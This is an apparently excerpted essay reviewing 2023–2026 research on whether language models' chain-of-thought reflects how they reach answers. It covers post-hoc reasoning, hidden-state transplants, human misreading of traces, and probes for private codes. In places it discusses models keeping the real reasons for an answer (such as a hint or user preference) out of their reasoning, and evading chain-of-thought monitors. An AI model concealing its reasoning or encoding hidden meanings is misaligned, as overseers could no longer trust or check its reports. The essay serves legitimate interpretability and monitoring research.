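Some evidence suggests that reasoning has little influence on a model's answer once the prompt contains a hint. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning after every step, had the model finish it 50 times from each cut, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They call a step consequential if it changes that share by more than 10 percentage points. They used 100 anecdotes in which people had judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint about the verdict, 58% of responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had at least one consequential step. With a hint, only 15% did. In those cases the model had usually settled on its answer before it wrote anything, so the text didn't have to contain the real reason.

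### Text written after the answer is settled

Even without a hint, a model may settle on its answer early. To test for this, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning after each sentence of reasoning and made the model answer immediately. This gave them a series of answers for each question, starting with the model's answer with no reasoning. They ignored any change of answer that didn't last for several sentences.

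With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. But the 32% is an average over very different tasks. The table shows how often the answer changed in each task, for Qwen3-4B and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 36.4% |
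| Problems with a numerical answer | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 2.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 3.9% |

The paper's title fits choosing a tool much better than calculating a number. The reasoning almost never made a difference when the models chose a tool, but in calculations they usually couldn't give their final answer until they had written some of the working.

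Some of the reasoning after the answer last changes is more than explanation. Someone who checks a sum and finds it correct keeps the same answer, but the check could have found an error. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) defines post-hoc reasoning more strictly, as reasoning produced after a conclusion "has already been guaranteed". An answer that doesn't change again was not necessarily guaranteed. Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to predict when a model could safely stop reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, it saved 500 tokens per question with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy, but saving 1,000 tokens on the numerical problems reduced accuracy by about 4%. The later tokens therefore improved accuracy a little, though not much for their length.

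*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives examples of how a model's written reasoning can fail to track its answer. In one, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was asked which of five students ran fastest. It gave the correct answer a probability of 0.97 from the first step, then spent ten more steps correctly working out average speeds. In another, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option, 1.58 meters per second, a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps of reasoning, even though the calculation in those steps arrived at 0.5.

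A reader who trusted the second text would be wrong about how the model reached its answer. It is simpler to suppose that the model didn't use the calculation than that "0.5 meters per second" was a code for 1.58.

### More in the vectors than in the words

A model's hidden vectors can also contain more than its text shows. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran two small open models on 1,319 school arithmetic problems, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt to give only the answer. They then copied the vector at a single reasoning token into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

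| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct without reasoning | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct after at least one transplant | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the problems the model got wrong while reasoning. For these problems, the text ended in a wrong answer even though an intermediate vector could lead to the right one.

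The last row is less impressive than it looks because one success among many attempts was enough. The researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, which would give some 2,400 attempts for 150 tokens of reasoning and Llama's 32 layers. A single transplant worked roughly a fifth to a third of the time, depending on the model and the layer.

After some transplants, Llama wrote out a full solution despite being told to give only the answer, and it was correct 62.5% of the time. When it gave just an answer, it was correct 10.8% of the time, hardly better than without a transplant. Many of the vectors may therefore have carried a tendency to work through the problem rather than the solution. As a control, the researchers replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same size, and only 20.7% of the transplants still worked. But random vectors wouldn't carry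 a tendency to reason either, so a vector from the reasoning about a different problem would be a better control.

Vectors from verbs and from the names of people and things worked more often than vectors from numbers. For Llama, the rate was 41.8% at verbs and 13.2% at the numbers going into a calculation. The vector at a verb such as "eats" contains information from everything before it, as the vectors at the filler dots do, so the higher rate at verbs doesn't show that the word "eats" itself encodes the solution.

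### What readers get wrong

These experiments compare the text with what happens inside the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, instead tested readers by asking them which earlier sentence in a piece of reasoning a later sentence depended on.

To find the correct answers, the researchers took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write the later sentence again. They made the model always choose the most probable token, so that chance couldn't cause a difference. Another language model scored the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less counted as a dependence and 8 or more as no dependence, and the researchers discarded the scores in between.

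They then recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees. Each answered 50 questions by choosing among four sentences, only one of which changed a given later sentence when deleted. Participants also saw the beginning of the new sentence the model wrote after the deletion. They were right 29.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science, experience with AI, and taking longer over a question made no significant difference.

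The majority did only somewhat better. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same option, that option was correct 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% for R1's reasoning but 20.9% for Qwen3's, which is below chance, so something in Qwen3's text led people toward wrong options rather than just leaving them to guess.

One question suggests what that might be. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find how many meters he runs in a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the obvious one is an earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 meters. Without the correct sentence, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find".

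The obvious choice is wrong because the problem also includes the 60-meter figure, so the model can still find it after the deletion. If someone has a phone number written down twice, crossing out one copy doesn't change which number they dial, but it would be odd to say they don't use what is written. The correct sentence states that the writer will go through the parts of the problem one by one, and the next sentences do so. Its ordinary meaning is enough to explain why deleting it changes what comes next.

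The study shows that people are bad at predicting what a deletion will do, which matters for anyone who reads a trace to find the decisive step. But Levy and colleagues go further and suggest that models use language under "vastly different rules than humans". To support that, they would need to know how well people do on the same test with reasoning that a person wrote. People might do just as badly, since people's written reasoning is also full of repetition and stock phrases. The problems were also easy enough for the models to get every one right, so many of the dependencies may concern the order in which a model mentioned things rather than how it found the answer.

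Language models are not much better than people at telling which reasoning steps matter. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem in which a small model wrote two similar-looking sentences saying that it might have made an error. The first questioned the set-up of the problem, and the chance that the model would reach its final answer didn't change. The second questioned the coordinates of point A, which turned out to have a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Only about 2% of steps had this kind of effect. Noise in the measurements limits how reliably any judge could find them, but the best untrained judge fell far short of that limit. Training helped a good deal for responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less for those that ended in a correct one.

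This too is compatible with the tokens having their ordinary meaning. Whether a step is consequential depends on what the model would have written without it, which is not part of the step's meaning. A reader can understand "maybe my error is in the coordinates" and still not know that the error was there.

### One channel for two jobs

Levy and colleagues end their paper on state by asking whether reasoning tokens could ever be a faithful explanation. They see a conflict because the same tokens would have to serve "two distinct masters". As state, the tokens need to contain only what the next step requires, but as an explanation they would also have to describe the steps already taken. The most useful state might be redundant or opaque to a reader, and forcing it into a clear story might remove something the computation needs. The model would also need information about how it was computing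 while it computed.

Long multiplication is a good test, because people designed it both for working and for checking. To multiply 347 by 26, a student writes:

1. 347 × 6 = 2,082
2. 347 × 20 = 6,940
3. 2,082 + 6,940 = 9,022

The last line needs only 2,082 and 6,940, so those two numbers are the state at that point, however the student found them.

But the student hasn't erased the first two lines, and a language model can't erase its earlier tokens, so a reader of the whole text sees every state in order. Because the state only grows, it is also a log of the results written so far, although Levy and colleagues contrast the two.

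How useful the page is depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know if 9,022 is correct can check the three lines by any method, regardless of how the student worked. Someone who wants to know which intermediate results the student used can also learn a lot from the page, provided the student really did add those two numbers. But the page doesn't show how the student found that 7 × 6 is 42. The student may have remembered it, or worked out 7 × 5 and added 7, and probably couldn't say which.

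So the same symbols can be working state, a proof that the answer is correct, and a partial explanation. Levy and colleagues set a higher standard. For an explanation to be faithful, they require the information the model uses to be identical to the information a reader extracts. Long multiplication fails that standard too, because it leaves out what happens within each step, but teachers still find it useful to ask students for their working.

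A model that can write tens of thousands of tokens has room for both the working and a commentary on it, but nothing keeps the commentary accurate. If the student writes 2,082 as 2,182, the answer comes out wrong, and training that rewards correct answers will discourage the mistake. But if the student falsely adds "I used the seven times table", the answer is unaffected, so this training doesn't discourage the false comment. The argument for fish in the hint example is commentary of this kind. This suggests that reasoning text is more trustworthy where later steps depend on it than where it only describes what the model is doing.

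Good working state can be a poor explanation. A model that has considered two ways of proving a theorem needs to write only its choice in order to continue, but a reader may care most about why it rejected the other. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even a faithful trace can make it difficult for users to find an error or judge how much to trust the answer.

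### When the text has to do the work

If working is more reliable than commentary, it would help to know which one a text is. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the text has to contain some of the computation. Levy and colleagues cite the paper as an example of models keeping relevant topics out of their reasoning, but as its title says, models struggle to evade monitors when the chain of thought is necessary.

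METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, similarly suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* thinking of the reasoning more as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory of earlier steps than as a story about how the model thinks.

The evidence broadly supports the distinction. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that models relied heavily on written reasoning for some tasks and not at all for others. Datta and colleagues found a similar contrast between calculating a number and choosing a tool. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in nearly all responses to hard competition problems, but in fewer responses to easier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its hint questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

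Two findings seem to conflict with the idea that written reasoning explains an answer better when the model needs it to solve the problem. In the hint experiment, models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. But a model given the answer in a hint no longer has to solve the problem, so the difficulty doesn't force it to write out its reasoning. Anthropic also trained Claude to rely more on its reasoning in difficult mathematics and coding. The training at first made Claude mention hints more often, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but the rates leveled off at 28% and 20%. Here too, the hint questions didn't need written reasoning, unlike the training tasks.

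The other finding, from Du and colleagues, is that when they turned on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode, which makes it reason at length, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". That doesn't follow, because their method lets the model go on reasoning after each cut. At the first step, the model can be likely to reach the right answer without having it yet. A student who is good at long multiplication will almost certainly find 347 × 26 with pencil and paper, and might well fail without them, even though no single written line raises the chance of success much. Du and colleagues make nearly the same point about logic problems, where a step can be necessary and still have no measured effect.

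Reasoning text can be necessary to a computation without being readable. The plus-ten program from the Catalan example needs its written numbers as much as the plain program does. Evidence that the text is necessary shows that it affects the result, but the text could still be in a private code. Showing that the words keep their ordinary meaning takes other evidence, such as the paraphrase tests on Claude's mathematics.

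A model can need tokens that have no content. One small model, for example, needed a string of dots to find three matching numbers, a task in which it could check many pairs in parallel. A standard transformer has to carry a computation through its choice of tokens only when the computation is a long chain of dependent steps. The argument therefore applies to tasks with many sequential steps, not to every task that a model fails without writing intermediate tokens.

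The reasoning text also doesn't have to include more than the task requires. A model that favors an answer because the user seems to want it may need only a single forward pass to take that into account, however long the rest of its reasoning is. A complicated plan to deceive the user would be more likely to leave traces in the text, because the model would have to work it out. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that a model may need its reasoning text to answer correctly, but still not rely on it exclusively or put all of its computation into words.

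The set of tasks that require written reasoning also changes as models improve. GPT-6 Astra can solve problems internally that earlier models had to work out in text, and the next model may not need written reasoning for tasks that require it today.

### Reading the state directly

No published method fully decodes reasoning tokens as state, as Levy and colleagues recommend, but several attempt parts of the task.

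One part is to find the sentences that affect the final answer. Levy and colleagues mention *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan and colleagues, as a starting point. Du and colleagues describe two of its measures. Resampling importance measures how much a model's final answers differ when it continues from just before a sentence rather than just after it. Counterfactual importance compares the original sentence with alternatives the model might have written, leaving out any that are too similar in meaning.

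Du and colleagues object that the first measure has no direction. If there are only two possible answers, a sentence that raises the chance of the right one from 52% to 94% gets the same score as one that lowers it from 48% to 6%. Their own measure keeps the sign:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *V*(*s*) is the chance of reaching the answer from the text *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance after the model adds the step *a*. For the check that found the wrong sign, *A* is 0.94 − 0.52, or 0.42. They also point out that the second measure becomes unreliable when a model almost always writes the same thing, because there are few different sentences to compare.

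The second measure has another limitation for testing the dual-semantics claim. It leaves out comparisons between sentences with similar meanings, and a private code could lie in the differences between those sentences. If "114 pens are left" and "114 pens remain" had different effects on a model, this measure would miss the difference. A researcher looking for a code would compare only such pairs. Measures of this kind can still narrow the search by identifying sentences whose effect is surprisingly large given their meaning.

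*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the effect of earlier reasoning steps on later ones from the internal mechanisms behind that effect. It studies only the effect, so its results don't show what happens inside the network.

In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine a model's hidden vectors. They start from the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a hidden vector could later lead a model to write. They group those words into 64 families, such as caution, arithmetic and constraint, and read one value for each family from the vector at every token. They mainly study gpt-oss-20b, using problems from mathematics competitions.

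In one example, two attempts at the same problem contained an identical stretch of 15 tokens, but the readings over that stretch differed, and only one attempt succeeded. The vectors at those tokens depend on all the text before them, which differed between the attempts, so the different readings need not mean that one text has two meanings. A person would also interpret "so this case is impossible" differently in two different proofs.

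In a trace of 23,000 tokens, the model never wrote any of the words from 31 of the 64 families, though the reading for at least one of those families kept changing. The readings also helped predict which attempts would succeed. Word counts alone ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 58% to 73% of the time, depending on the reasoning setting, and adding the readings raised this to between 72% and 83%. Word counts ignore word order, however, so this doesn't prove that the vectors contain more than a careful reader could find in the full text. Chen and colleagues also say that the readings don't predict the outcome before the model has committed to an answer.

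Two of their findings bear more directly on meaning. First, when the model wrote a word from a family, the reading for that family rose sharply, but it didn't rise when the model wrote words from other families. This is what we would expect if the words had their ordinary meaning, although it follows partly from the design, since the lens is designed to find vectors that lead to those words. Second, when Chen and colleagues strengthened the parts of the network they had labeled as case-splitting, the model wrote one "Case" heading after another, 100 of them in one attempt, and stopped solving any problems. An equally strong change to unrelated parts reduced accuracy as much but never produced the headings.

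Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the vectors for a known solution and usually found one when the model answered correctly. But the vectors came from latent reasoning in versions of GPT-2 Small, a very small and old model, so the result provides little direct evidence about what the words of a reasoning text mean to a model. The search also worked less well on longer problems. For one of the two methods they tested, the success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones.

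Their failures show how hard it would be to recognize a private code this way. In one case, the model seemed to have added 36, 40 and 46 at once, while the expected solution first added 36 and 40 to get 76. In another, it probably represented 30% as "30", while the search was for 30 divided by 100. The model's reasoning was ordinary in both cases, but the search missed it because it differed slightly from the expected steps. The search would have failed in the same way if the model had used a code.

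Decoders that translate vectors into ordinary words share this problem. They can find ordinary content, but when they find none, the vectors may hold a code or the method may just be weak. Decoders also work better with hints about what to look for. When Brauer and colleagues asked a second model to work out what the first had computed over its filler dots, even their neutral prompt for the addition problems included how many numbers to find.

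Reading the vectors in a single trace also can't separate a token's contribution from that of the earlier text. To separate them, a researcher would have to replace a word with a synonym, keep everything before it the same, and compare the readings and the answer. Chen and colleagues' readout would suit this test. If replacing "remain" with "are left" consistently changed a reading unrelated to leftovers, and the answer changed with it, researchers would have a specific second meaning to investigate.
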